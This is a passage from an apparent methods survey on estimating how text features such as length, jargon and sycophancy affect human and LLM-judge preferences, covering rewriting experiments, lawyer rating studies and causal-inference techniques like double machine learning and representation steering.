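For length, GPT-4o was instructed to make the answer longer or shorter "but change *nothing* else". No writer can follow this literally, because the added words have to be about something. GPT-4o can repeat a point, explain it more fully or add a new one.

*VoirDire* (2026), a method for calibrating LLM judges, uses a much narrower instruction. The rewriter must remove only redundancy and filler, keep every fact, number, name and claim, and add nothing new. Comparing the original answer with this rewrite measures the effect of wordiness with the facts held fixed, whereas asking for a more comprehensive answer mostly measures the effect of information. An analyst might report either result as the effect of length, but the two could have opposite signs, as they did for the tripled and the comprehensive answers that Hu and colleagues tested.

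The same ambiguity affects other features. Reber and colleagues note that an instruction to make an answer "more helpful" doesn't specify how, while an instruction to add relevant information or clarification is more specific. They think some ambiguity is unavoidable and recommend reading the rewrites and revising the instruction until it does what the analyst intends. When asked to increase complexity, GPT-4o often wrote pompous prose. In one rewrite, a woman who had "married" a prince in the original "entered into matrimony" with him. The finding that OffsetBias penalizes complexity may therefore mean only that it penalizes this style, which many readers would want it to do.

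Reading the rewrites also revealed obvious failures. When an answer was a question, GPT-4o tended to answer it instead of rewriting it, until the instruction forbade this. Language models with safety training tended not to make an answer less helpful when instructed to. Some features also don't apply to some texts. In a neutral question about folding clothes, the two rewrites for sentiment changed "always the same size" to "annoyingly the same size".

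One solution is to count everything the rewriting instruction changes as part of the feature. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2024) does this for social media posts, which a language model can rewrite to sound angrier, for example. The paper defines the effect as the difference in outcome between the rewritten post and the original. Any typos the model corrects then count as part of the treatment, so one rewrite is enough. This measure suits a developer who plans to run every answer through the same rewriter before users see it, but it doesn't isolate the effect of anger itself. Guo and colleagues advise anyone using the method to check that the instruction changes only the intended property.

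Single rewrites are also common in reward model training. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use them as approximate counterfactuals and acknowledge that a rewrite may also change other features, for example by making an answer longer as well as clearer.

Even with a fixed instruction, the result can depend on which model does the rewriting. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared models that paraphrased their own reasoning, the text they produce on the way to an answer, with a single larger model that rewrote the reasoning for all of them. The estimated effect changed sign depending on the rewriter in 18 of 52 comparisons. The larger model's wordy versions were typically 17% to 45% longer than the models' own, so the two kinds of rewriter had not applied the same treatment.

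Automatic checks can catch some of these problems. *VoirDire* accepts a rewritten pair only if it meets conditions on word overlap, length and similar measures. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has two LLM judges score each rewrite from 1 to 10 on whether it adds or removes the intended property and preserves the rest. But discarding poor rewrites limits the estimate to answers in which a model could change the feature cleanly. A compliment that can be deleted without changing the content, for example, may affect readers less than praise that is part of the advice.

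## Showing human judges edited answers

Reber and colleagues used reward models to score rewritten answers. Two other groups showed altered answers to people. One had a language model change a single feature of an answer, then asked people to choose between the versions. The other had lawyers compare pairs of legal answers in which the better answer was almost always longer, then lengthened the worse answers to see whether the lawyers' choices changed.

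### Five features, 100 pairs each

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they collected 100 questions and had GPT-4o answer them. GPT-4o then rewrote every answer twice, first to strengthen the feature and then to weaken it, as in Reber and colleagues' method. People compared the two rewrites.

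The researchers chose questions to suit each feature. For length, structure and jargon, they used questions from Chatbot Arena users. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", because an assistant can agree only with a user who has taken a side. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language technology, where a vague answer is clearly worse.

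Three people judged each pair. Each chose one answer or declared a tie, and gave a short reason. Most judges were paid participants from the online platform Prolific, who could judge at most three pairs per feature. The vagueness questions required expertise, so three of the authors judged those pairs. They knew what the experiment was about and could probably recognize the vague version, so the vagueness result is less reliable than the others.

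Four reward models and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) then chose between the same answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared them with people on two measures:

- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which a judge chooses the version with more of the feature.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which a model's choice differs from that of the human majority.

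Suppose there are ten pairs, and most people choose the sycophantic version in pairs 1 to 5 while a model chooses it in pairs 1 to 8. The skew is 50% for people and 80% for the model. Miscalibration is 30%, because the model and most people differ on pairs 6, 7 and 8. If the model chose the sycophantic version in pairs 6 to 10 instead, its skew would also be 50%, but its miscalibration would be 100%.

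### Where people and models disagreed

People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 60.1%. People chose the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, and the reward models chose it in 47.5%. The reward models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

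People chose the sycophantic version about half the time. The LLM judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, and the reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. A developer who used one of the LLM judges to predict how users would react to flattery would expect a large gain that the human votes don't show.

The human figure comes from people who read an answer that agreed with somebody else's opinion. They might react differently if an assistant endorsed their own. GPT-4o was also instructed not to overdo it.

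Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly the difference in a feature between two answers correlated with which answer was chosen. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. They describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices, but the direction also differs, since the model tended to choose answers with more of a feature and people, on average, were slightly less likely to choose them. The human average is small partly because it combines features that people liked, such as structure, with others they disliked.

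People's preferences about jargon differed greatly between ordinary and edited pairs. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, people preferred the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained it. In the edited pairs, people preferred the answer with jargon 20.9% of the time. This may be partly because jargon often accompanies expert knowledge outside the experiment. GPT-4o's jargon may also have been unusually heavy. In the paper's example, "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" becomes "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

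### What 100 pairs and a majority vote can resolve

Excluding pairs that ended in a tie or a three-way split left 89 pairs for length and 85 for sycophancy. The 33.7% for length is 30 of 89 pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so people clearly preferred the shorter version. For sycophancy, the margin is about 11 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 39% to 61%.

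That is too imprecise to detect effects as small as those Sharma and colleagues estimated from existing votes, where no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 points. An experiment would need about 540 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 56% win rate from 50%. The gap between people and LLM judges on sycophancy is much larger than the margin of error, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it.

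Majority voting hides how much the raters disagreed. The published agreement rates imply that all three raters chose the same answer in only 14 of the 89 pairs for length (16%) and 19 of the 85 for sycophancy (22%). Three coin flips all match 25% of the time. Raters could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity less likely, so these figures don't prove that they chose at random. The strong preferences on jargon and structure also suggest that the Prolific raters were paying attention. But there is little sign that they agreed on which answers sycophancy improved and which it made worse.

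This affects how to interpret the reward models' miscalibration. The models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs. If a second panel of three people would have disagreed with the first nearly as often, most of that figure reflects variation among people rather than a defect in the models.

A majority vote also exaggerates a mild preference. If each rater independently has a 61% chance of choosing the shorter answer, the majority of three will choose it 66% of the time, which matches the result for length. The 61% is a better estimate of how often a single user would choose the shorter answer.

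Raters often disagree because their tastes differ. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers, and found conflicting preferences in more than 30% of pairs. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the conflicts they sampled from one dataset and 44% from the other. If two raters want a short answer and one wants detail, a majority vote records only the preference for the short answer. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed, even when the training data included every individual vote.

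### Reversing which answer is longer

In the edited pairs, a language model tried to change an answer's length without changing its quality. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started with answers that differed in both. It compared methods of grading legal work on 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as finding the contract provisions that a change of ownership would trigger. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote excellent, good and intermediate answers to each task, following instructions that set the level of six qualities, including analytical depth, completeness and nuance.

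The answer labeled "better" in each pair is therefore the one written to the higher standard. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience considered the differences realistic, but some pairs may be labeled wrongly.

Fifty-one practising lawyers made 1,530 choices between answers at different levels and chose the better answer 66.9% of the time. But a model that tries to be complete and nuanced also writes more, and the better answer was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. The lawyers may therefore have been choosing based on quality, length, or both.

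The size of the difference in length hardly mattered. Lawyers chose the better answer 64.0% of the time when the answers differed by no more than 337 words, and 65.7% of the time when they differed by at least 962. This counts against the idea that each extra word makes lawyers more likely to choose an answer. They might still favour whichever answer looks longer, regardless of how much longer it is.

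To test this, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent answer in each pair and generated a new version of the worse one that was longer. If the excellent answer had w_E words and the worse one had w_B, the new version's target was

T = 2w_E − w_B.

For example, if the excellent answer has 2,000 words and the intermediate one has 1,000, the target is 3,000 words, which makes the intermediate answer 1,000 words longer than the excellent one instead of 1,000 words shorter. The researchers kept the same model and quality instructions but added a word count to the prompt. They accepted the first complete answer that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent one.

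Twelve of the original lawyers returned and made 300 choices. Each new pair replaced one that the same lawyer had already judged, so differences between lawyers can't explain the change:

| Excellent answer against | Choices | Chosen when longer | Chosen when shorter | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 |

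The confidence interval for the overall drop runs from 11.3 to 41.1 points. It is wide because only twelve people made the choices, but it excludes zero, so making the worse answer longer clearly made lawyers more likely to choose it.

### Splitting the preference into two parts

Yang and colleagues then estimated how much of the original preference went with length. They assume that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else about the comparison changes. With L for the part that goes with length and Q for the remainder, both in percentage points, the two win rates are

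before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7.

Half the difference between the win rates gives L = 13.3. Their average is 57.0, so Q = 7.0. Under these assumptions, length accounts for about 66% of the 20.3 points by which the original win rate exceeded 50%. The assumptions also imply that lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57% of the time if both answers were equally long. The interval for L runs from 5.7 to 20.5 and the interval for Q from 0.7 to 13.2, so length could explain less than half of the advantage or nearly all of it.

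Even a precise value of L would not measure a bias toward length. Yang and colleagues explain that longer answers may contain more useful analysis, and that regenerating an answer to reach a word count may change its quality in other ways. Suppose lawyers care only about analysis, not length. The excellent answer has more analysis than the original intermediate one, so it wins 70.3% of the time, a 20.3-point advantage. The new intermediate answer is three times as long as the original one and has more analysis than the excellent answer, which now wins 43.7% of the time, a 6.3-point disadvantage. These are the same win rates as before, so the formulas again give L = 13.3, even though the lawyers ignored length.

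L can also understate the appeal of length. If the model reached its word count by repeating itself, the new answer may be worse than the one it replaced, and lawyers would then be less likely to choose it.

The assumption of symmetry is doubtful too, because the reversed difference in length matches the original in words but not in proportion. The excellent answers were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones, and the new intermediate answers were about one and a half times as long as the excellent ones. Judging by the votes on compar:IA, the French site, readers seem to respond to relative differences. If the lawyers do too, the reversed difference was only about 60% as large as the original one. For the pairs of excellent and intermediate answers, L would then be about 20 points instead of 15.8, and Q about 5 instead of 8.6. But the size of the difference hardly mattered in the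 original pairs, which supports assuming symmetry.

Judges' experience may also affect their choices. In the original comparisons, lawyers with four to seven years of practice chose the better, longer answer 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with at least 20 years. The senior lawyers may be less impressed by length, or they may disagree with the instructions about what makes legal work good. There were only seven senior lawyers, so a few individuals could also account for the difference.

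### Automatic judges on the same answers

Several LLM judges also compared the original legal answers. GPT-5.4 chose the better one 59.9% of the time, less often than the lawyers. GPT-5.4-mini did so 70.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 85.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 89.0%. Opus 4.8 may have scored highest because it is the best judge of legal work or because it favors longer answers. Its choices on the reversed pairs would help show which explanation is right.

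Yang and colleagues also tried to predict choices from surface features alone, including word count, sentence length, readability and the number of headings and list items. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.67 for the lawyers. They were less accurate for GPT-5.4, at 0.57, and more accurate for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, at 0.75. This again leaves open whether a judge was responding to the features or to the quality that accompanied them.

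*DeepRepoQA* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, because people and LLM judges scored the same answers to questions about software code. LLM scores tended to be higher relative to human scores when answers were longer, but the correlation was only 0.18, and length accounted for about 3% of the variation in the gap between the scores. In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a stronger association when automatic judges ranked several answers to the same question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher in one dataset and up to 3 places higher in another. Without human rankings of those answers, it is unclear whether people would have rewarded the extra length less.

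The gap between people and automatic judges therefore varies in both size and direction. A correction that a developer derives from one judge and one feature may widen the gap for another judge or feature.

### Can length change while the content stays the same?

Raters recruited through Prolific mostly rejected the longer version of an answer, while lawyers became more likely to choose an answer after it was lengthened. The raters and tasks differed, and so did the material added to lengthen the answers.

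For the Prolific pairs, GPT-4o had the same instruction as in Reber and colleagues' experiments, to change only the length. In the paper's illustration, the short answer is that regular exercise "improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress". The long version adds a fact (a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day), jargon ("cortisol levels associated with stress" instead of stress) and a hedge (people "may experience" the benefits). Someone who prefers the short version may dislike any of these additions, or just the clumsy prose.

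In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants a language model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions, each with an explanation of one of three lengths. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length brought no gain in accuracy. But a longer explanation can also contain more reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that people responded to the number of words.

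Small changes in length are easier to isolate. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had a language model add a few explanatory or transitional phrases to answers without altering their meaning, and human evaluators found no significant loss of quality. Larger cuts soon remove relevant content. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), two annotators labelled the content of 500 answers from ten language models. About 18% was irrelevant and 5% was conversational padding, while 21% was additional information and 11.5% was explanation. An editor could cut roughly a quarter of a typical answer without losing anything relevant, but cutting half would mean deleting most of the additional information and explanation too.

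Adding padding to an answer is easier than finding answers that are already padded, but it makes the answer worse. Hu and colleagues asked for long answers full of broad, unrelated details, with about as much measured information as the originals. GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred the originals by a wide margin.

Cutting the end off an answer seems to avoid these problems because it leaves the remaining words untouched. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, measured what such a cut removes. To test how the length of training examples affects a model, Han shortened 519 answers with a median length of 1,076 characters. Each short version kept only the opening of the original, typically about 143 characters, and stopped at the end of a sentence.

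| Share of answers with | Full answer | Truncated answer |
|---|---|---|
| A clarifying question | 33.7% | 8.7% |
| A request for more information | 25.4% | 7.1% |
| A hedge | 51.5% | 23.5% |
| A formatted list | 58.0% | 15.2% |

The opening of an answer usually commits to a position, and the qualifications and questions come later. If people rated the full answers higher than the truncated ones, an analyst could not tell whether they valued the length, the caution or the lists. (Han used the texts only for training, and nobody rated them.)

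Han then built short answers that kept the hedges and questions. This fixed one difference from the full answers, but more of the new answers ended with a question (15.2%, compared with 4.6% of the full ones), since a short answer that includes a clarifying question often has to end with it. This new difference might matter to a rater, because a final question is a request for the user to do something.

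An experimenter can avoid some of this ambiguity by deciding in advance what the extra words will contain. For instance, people could rate two longer versions of a legal answer, one with 300 words of repetition and one with 300 words of further analysis. A developer deciding whether to trim an assistant's answers needs to know which kind of text this would remove.

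## Statistical methods that separate a feature from the rest of a text

Controlling what is added to an answer requires producing new answers and collecting new ratings. Some statistical methods try to use fewer edits, or none. The analyst labels the feature in each text, uses a machine-learning model to turn the rest of the text into numbers, and compares texts with similar numbers. Style-controlled leaderboards adjust for a few hand-picked features, but these methods don't require the analyst to list the confounders in advance.

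The approach comes from political science. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer (2021) study properties of texts, such as an attack on a rival in a campaign advertisement, which they call latent treatments. Randomly assigning whole texts doesn't isolate the effect of one property, so they set out extra assumptions under which it can be isolated. The main one, as *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* describes it, is that the unmeasured parts of a text that affect readers are unrelated to the measured ones. This is rarely true of ordinary writing, so later methods also try to measure the rest of the text.

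### Too little in the representation, or too much

The 200 hypothetical answers show the difficulty. Flattery adds 0.5 points to any answer's rating, but only 30 of the 100 flattering answers are good, compared with 70 of the 100 plain ones. Suppose nobody has labelled quality, so the analyst relies on a numerical representation of each text. Suppose also that the word "brilliant" appears in every flattering answer and in no plain one.

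| The representation records | Flattering and plain answers in each group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | All: 100 and 100 | −0.7 |
| Quality | Good: 30 and 70. Poor: 70 and 30 | +0.5 |
| Quality and the word "brilliant" | Good: 30 and 0, or 0 and 70. Poor: 70 and 0, or 0 and 30 | None |

With the richest representation, no group contains both flattering and plain answers. A regression will still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating. Language models represent a text with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so their representations are usually this rich.

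Statisticians describe this problem using the **propensity score**, the probability that a text has the feature given everything the analyst adjusts for. If the analyst adjusts only for quality, the score is 0.3 for good answers and 0.7 for poor ones. Adjusting for the word "brilliant" as well makes the score 0 or 1 for every answer.

Neubrander and colleagues show that overlap must be small when the feature is easy to guess from the representation. If R is the error rate of the best possible classifier for this task, the share of texts with a propensity score between α and 1 − α is at most R/α, because the classifier has at least an α chance of being wrong about each such text. If a classifier is wrong about only 1% of texts, at most 10% of them have scores between 0.1 and 0.9. In the example, a classifier that knows only the quality of an answer guesses flattery correctly 70% of the time,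 so one that does better must be detecting the flattery itself. With real data, nobody knows the highest accuracy a classifier could reach without detecting the feature itself.

Erasing everything in the representation that predicts flattery also erases the confounder, quality, because quality predicts flattery. In a simulation by Neubrander and colleagues with a true effect of 0.5, a standard erasure technique gave the same average bias, 0.110, as no adjustment.

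They propose masking, which hides the words that define the feature before the model computes its representation. In the same simulation, masking reduced the bias to about 0.009 and cut the share of texts with propensity scores below 0.1 or above 0.9 from 99.98% to 1.7%. They also applied it to 8,000 complaints to a US financial regulator to test whether hedged wording affects the chance that the company replies on time. Hedged complaints were 3.3 percentage points less likely to get a timely reply. After adjustment, they were 0.6 points less likely, with an interval from −3.5 to +2.3 points, so hedging may have little or no effect there.

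Masking works best when a word list defines the feature. A list can define stock compliments, but an answer can also flatter someone by praising their plan in words that describe the plan. The masks can also reveal the feature, since an answer without compliments has no masks. To limit this problem, Neubrander and colleagues train the model on masked texts but use the full texts when they estimate the effect.

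### Adjusting for two predicted ratings

Masking requires the analyst to know which words carry the feature. In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch avoid this requirement by considering which parts of a text the analyst needs to adjust for. The word "brilliant" reveals that an answer flatters, but if it affects the rating only by flattering, it isn't a confounder and the analyst can discard it. Discarding it may restore overlap, which is why they call the violation apparent.

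To find out which information can be left out, the researchers train a language model to predict two ratings for every text, one with the feature and one without it. The analyst then adjusts only for these two numbers. In the example, a perfect model would predict 8.5 with flattery and 8.0 without it for every good answer, and 5.5 and 5.0 for every poor one, whether or not the answer actually flatters. The 30 flattering and 70 plain answers that share the pair (8.5, 8.0) are comparable again, although the model was given no information about quality.

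The data don't show how people would rate a flattering answer without its flattery, so the model must predict this from ratings of plain answers with similar content. Simply averaging the differences between the predicted ratings with and without flattery would carry any prediction errors into the estimate.

**Double machine learning** corrects for such mistakes. One model predicts the ratings, m₁ with the feature and m₀ without it, and another estimates the propensity score p. With T equal to 1 for texts that have the feature and 0 for the others, and Y for the actual rating, the average treatment effect is the mean over all texts of

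m₁ − m₀ + T(Y − m₁)/p − (1 − T)(Y − m₀)/(1 − p).

The first two terms are the predicted effect. The other terms correct it using the prediction errors, with more weight on rarer kinds of text. Suppose the model predicts 8.9 for good flattering answers when the truth is 8.5. The predicted effect for good answers becomes 0.9, which is 0.4 too high. Each of the 30 good flattering answers has an error of −0.4, and dividing by p = 0.3 gives −1.33. Averaged over all 100 good answers, the correction is −0.4, so the estimate is 0.5 again.

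The estimate is right if either model is right. When both are somewhat wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors, which is much smaller than either error if both are small. Analysts also split the data and predict each part with models trained on the other, so a model can't do well by memorizing the texts it predicts.

Overlap matters because dividing by a small propensity score p magnifies errors. With p = 0.01, an error of 0.4 would count as 40 points.

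Gui and Veitch use a version of this formula that averages over only the texts that have the feature, which estimates the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT). They tested it on 10,685 Amazon music reviews, where the feature was whether the review gave five stars or at most two. They generated the outcome with a formula, so they knew the true effect. When the outcome was noisy, their method was off by 0.002 to 0.089 on average, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for averaging the predicted differences. However, their method's nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 57% to 87% of the time, and those from simple averaging almost never did.

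Their application to real data used the same kind of complaints as the hedging study, but measured the effect of politeness. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a timely reply before adjustment, and 20 points more likely after it. Such a large change is suspect because it depends entirely on how the model represents the rest of the text. When Neubrander and colleagues applied the method to other Amazon reviews, only about 2% to 6% of the texts had propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9. The two predicted ratings apparently still contained information about the feature.

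### Using a language model's own numbers

Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, offer an explanation for that failure. Gui and Veitch train their language model to predict the feature along with the ratings so that it won't discard confounders, but this also encourages the model to keep the words that reveal the feature. Imai and Nakamura leave out that training goal and get the representation from the model that writes the texts.

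1. An open language model writes the texts, or repeats existing texts word for word. Imai and Nakamura use Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and switch off random word choice, so that the model's internal numbers fully determine the text.
2. Readers assigned at random rate the texts, and people or a word list label the feature.
3. The analyst saves the model's internal representation of each text. In principle this is 4,096 numbers for every token. In practice the numbers for the last token usually suffice, because the model computes them from everything that came before.
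4. A neural network compresses these numbers into a smaller set, called the deconfounder, and predicts the rating from it. The network has one branch for texts with the feature and another for texts without it. Because the branches already account for the feature, the compressed numbers don't need to.
5. A separate model estimates the propensity score from the deconfounder, and double machine learning produces the effect.

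The deconfounder keeps information that helps predict the rating beyond what the feature alone predicts. It can be correlated with the feature, as any confounder is, but should not completely determine the feature.

For this to work, the feature and the rest of the text must be **separable**. The rating must depend on the feature and on other properties of the text, the other properties must not determine the feature, and changing the feature must not change them. In other words, one must be able to imagine the same text with and without the feature. This is easy for a politician's military service, but separability fails for length and for flattery that replaces criticism.

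Imai and Nakamura tested the method on an earlier experiment by Fong and Grimmer, in which participants read Wikipedia biographies of congressional candidates and rated how warmly they felt about each candidate from 0 to 100. Imai and Nakamura had Llama repeat the biographies to obtain the representations. The feature was a military background, which they detected by the words "military", "veteran" and "army". It was present in the biographies for 362 of the 5,291 ratings they analysed.

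| Method | Effect on the rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and Nakamura's | +4.9 | 1.9 to 8.6 |
| Predicted ratings alone, from another language model | −4.3 | −4.3 to −4.2 |
| Gui and Veitch's | +45.7 | 33.7 to 57.7 |

An effect of 46 points on a 100-point scale is hardly credible. In that analysis, all 5,291 propensity scores were below 0.01 or above 0.99, so the corrections in the formula had very large weights. The estimate of 4.9 is believable and in the same direction as the association Fong and Grimmer found in the same data. But nobody knows the true effect, so plausibility is the only reason to prefer this estimate. The word list is also crude, since "veteran" in a phrase like "veteran legislator" may not refer to military service.

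Simulations with known effects give stronger evidence. Imai and Nakamura had Llama write 4,000 biographies and computed ratings from the biographies' content. When the feature was separable from the confounders, the 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. When the feature and a confounder were overlapping topics, both involving words such as "college", "elected" and "senator", every method failed, including theirs. With their method, the propensity scores of texts without the feature clustered near zero, which was at least a warning sign.

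They also suggest having a person or a language model change only the feature, then collecting new ratings to check whether the estimate stays the same. This repeats the rewriting experiment, including its problem of unintended changes to the text, and anyone who can run that experiment well needs the adjustment less.

The method assumes that everyone agrees on whether a text has the feature, but raters often disagree about whether a text is sycophantic. For such cases, Imai and Nakamura propose an extension that estimates the effect of perceiving the feature. It uses the feature itself as the source of variation in what people perceive.

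### Steering a model and removing the trace

Feldman and colleagues change texts by altering the internal state of the model that writes them. At each token, this state is a list of several thousand numbers, most of which help represent many concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the list by combining a few directions at a time from a much larger dictionary. The dictionaries in this study have about 16,000 or 131,000 entries, many of which correspond to something a person can recognize, such as insults or references to Marxism.

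Feldman and colleagues find candidate features using labelled texts, such as civil and uncivil comments at city council meetings in California. They look for dictionary entries that consistently help predict the label, then choose by hand those that make sense as hypotheses. They change a feature by "steering", which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's state at every token while the model writes.

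Steering is imprecise and can change more than the intended behavior. In one published example, a model replies as a council member to a resident who wants leaf blowers banned, while the direction for insults is applied at different strengths. At zero strength, the model thanks the resident and supports the ban. At a moderate strength, it is still polite but argues against a ban. At a high strength, it mocks the resident's "failed attempts at relevance". Comparing reactions to the unsteered reply and the mocking one would therefore partly measure the effect of disagreement.

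The analyst therefore has to adjust for the rest of the text, but this raises the same problem as before, because a full representation of the text predicts the feature almost perfectly. Feldman and colleagues use residualization. They predict each number in the representation from the feature and keep only the difference between the actual and predicted values. A simpler variant discards the dimension along which the texts differ most, because that dimension tends to carry much of the information about the feature.

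They tested both variants on simulated outcomes with a true average effect of 5. The table gives the average size of the bias for features that responded reasonably well to steering:

| Model that wrote the texts | Full representation | Residualized | One dimension dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.25 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.89 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.08 | 1.58 | 1.13 |

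Adjusting for the full representation is barely better than always answering zero, which would give a bias of 5. Residualization removes most of the bias, but what remains is still 20% to 30% of the true effect. It can also fail badly. Its average bias was 379 for features that responded poorly to steering in Qwen, compared with 0.8 for dropping one dimension.

The simulation was also easier than real data would be, because Feldman and colleagues computed the outcomes from the feature and the residualized representation. The part they had removed therefore couldn't affect the outcome, whereas in real texts it can. If the 200 hypothetical answers are scored 1 for good and 0 for poor, the average is 0.3 for flattering answers and 0.7 for plain ones. Residualization subtracts these averages, so both groups now average zero, and a linear regression that adjusts for the new scores gives an effect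 of −0.7, the same as with no adjustment. A more flexible model could identify residuals of 0.7 and 0.3 as both belonging to good answers, but it would then also identify which of the two answers flatters.

Feldman and colleagues prove that the bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ measures how much the other properties still differ between texts with and without the feature after adjustment, and L measures how strongly the outcome responds to those properties. If steering toward insults also reverses the reply's position, and residualization removes information about that reversal from the representation, δ stays large and the guarantee is weak. Residualization is therefore safest when steering has changed little besides the feature.

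### Letting the data suggest features

Searching for dictionary entries is useful even without steering, because developers may not know what raters respond to. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, applied this search to 27,734 pairs of chatbot answers with human votes, from PRISM, Chatbot Arena and a third dataset. They trained a small sparse autoencoder on the difference between the representations of the two answers, had a language model describe each of the 32 resulting features, and tested the descriptions on other pairs. Eighteen descriptions passed this test, compared with four for an older technique.

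Some of these features would be hard to think of beforehand. Three LLM judges tended to prefer answers that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the opposite. Another feature contrasts fulfilling harmful requests with refusing them, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the fulfilling answer about six percentage points less than people did.

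These figures come from a regression that holds length and the other discovered features constant, so they are associations, like those in the earlier regressions on votes. Wedgwood and colleagues also removed prompts with an objectively correct answer. Their results are best used as a list of features to test on new data, because the features that look strongest in one dataset probably look that strong partly by chance.

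Wibisono and Wang search directly for the feature with the largest causal effect. Each candidate feature assigns every text a score between a small number ε and 1 − ε. The score is treated as the probability that the text has the feature, so no text is certain to have it or lack it. This builds overlap into the definition. They also restrict the search to features a writer could change. The lecturer in their example can make a course description more concrete but can't turn a statistics course into a chemistry course.

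### How wrong could the estimate be?

All these methods depend on a representation that may omit something important. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, calculate how much an omission could matter. They divide a text into focal language (the feature under study) and non-focal language (everything else). The isolated effect is the average change in the outcome when the focal language changes but the distribution of non-focal language stays the same. They contrast it with the natural effect, which includes the effect of whatever usually accompanies the feature. In the 200 answers, the isolated effect of flattery is +0.5 and the natural effect is −0.7.

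Lin and colleagues estimate the isolated effect with a formula of the same kind as in double machine learning. They then apply a general result on omitted variables:

size of the bias ≤ σ · ν · C_Y · C_D.

- σ measures fidelity. It is the typical error when a model predicts the rating from the feature and the representation, so a smaller value is better.
- ν measures overlap. It is the typical size of the weights in the formula, 1/p for texts with the feature and 1/(1 − p) for the others. It is 2 when every propensity score is 0.5 and about 10 when every score is 0.01 or 0.99.
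- C_Y and C_D express how much the omitted language would add to predicting the rating and the weights. The analyst can't estimate them from the data and has to choose plausible values.

A richer representation usually lowers σ but raises ν, so their product reflects the same dilemma as the table of 200 answers.

Suppose the analyst adjusts the ratings of those answers for quality, and ratings typically differ from the prediction by 1.5 points. With propensity scores of 0.3 and 0.7, ν is 2.18. If C_Y and C_D are both 0.3, the bias is at most 1.5 × 2.18 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.29, so the effect lies between 0.21 and 0.79, before allowing for sampling error. If ν were 10, the same C_Y and C_D would widen that range to between −0.85 and 1.85.

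Lin and colleagues summarize this in a robustness value, the size of the estimate divided by σν. Here it is 0.5 / (1.5 × 2.18) = 0.15. The omission can't reverse the sign of the effect as long as C_Y × C_D is below 0.15, for example if both are below 0.39. To judge whether an omission that strong is likely, the analyst can leave out something known to matter and measure how much predictive power drops.

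They tried this on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide. The feature was which drug the writer took, the outcome was whether the writer had lost more than 5% of their body weight, and a clinical trial supplied the true effect. Leaving out relevant categories of words, such as those about exercise or healing, didn't bring the bound near zero. Hiding drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss" brought it closer, but it stayed positive. But every estimate's 95% interval included both the true effect and zero. The bound covers only bias from omitted language, so an estimate can be robust to that bias and still be too noisy to use.

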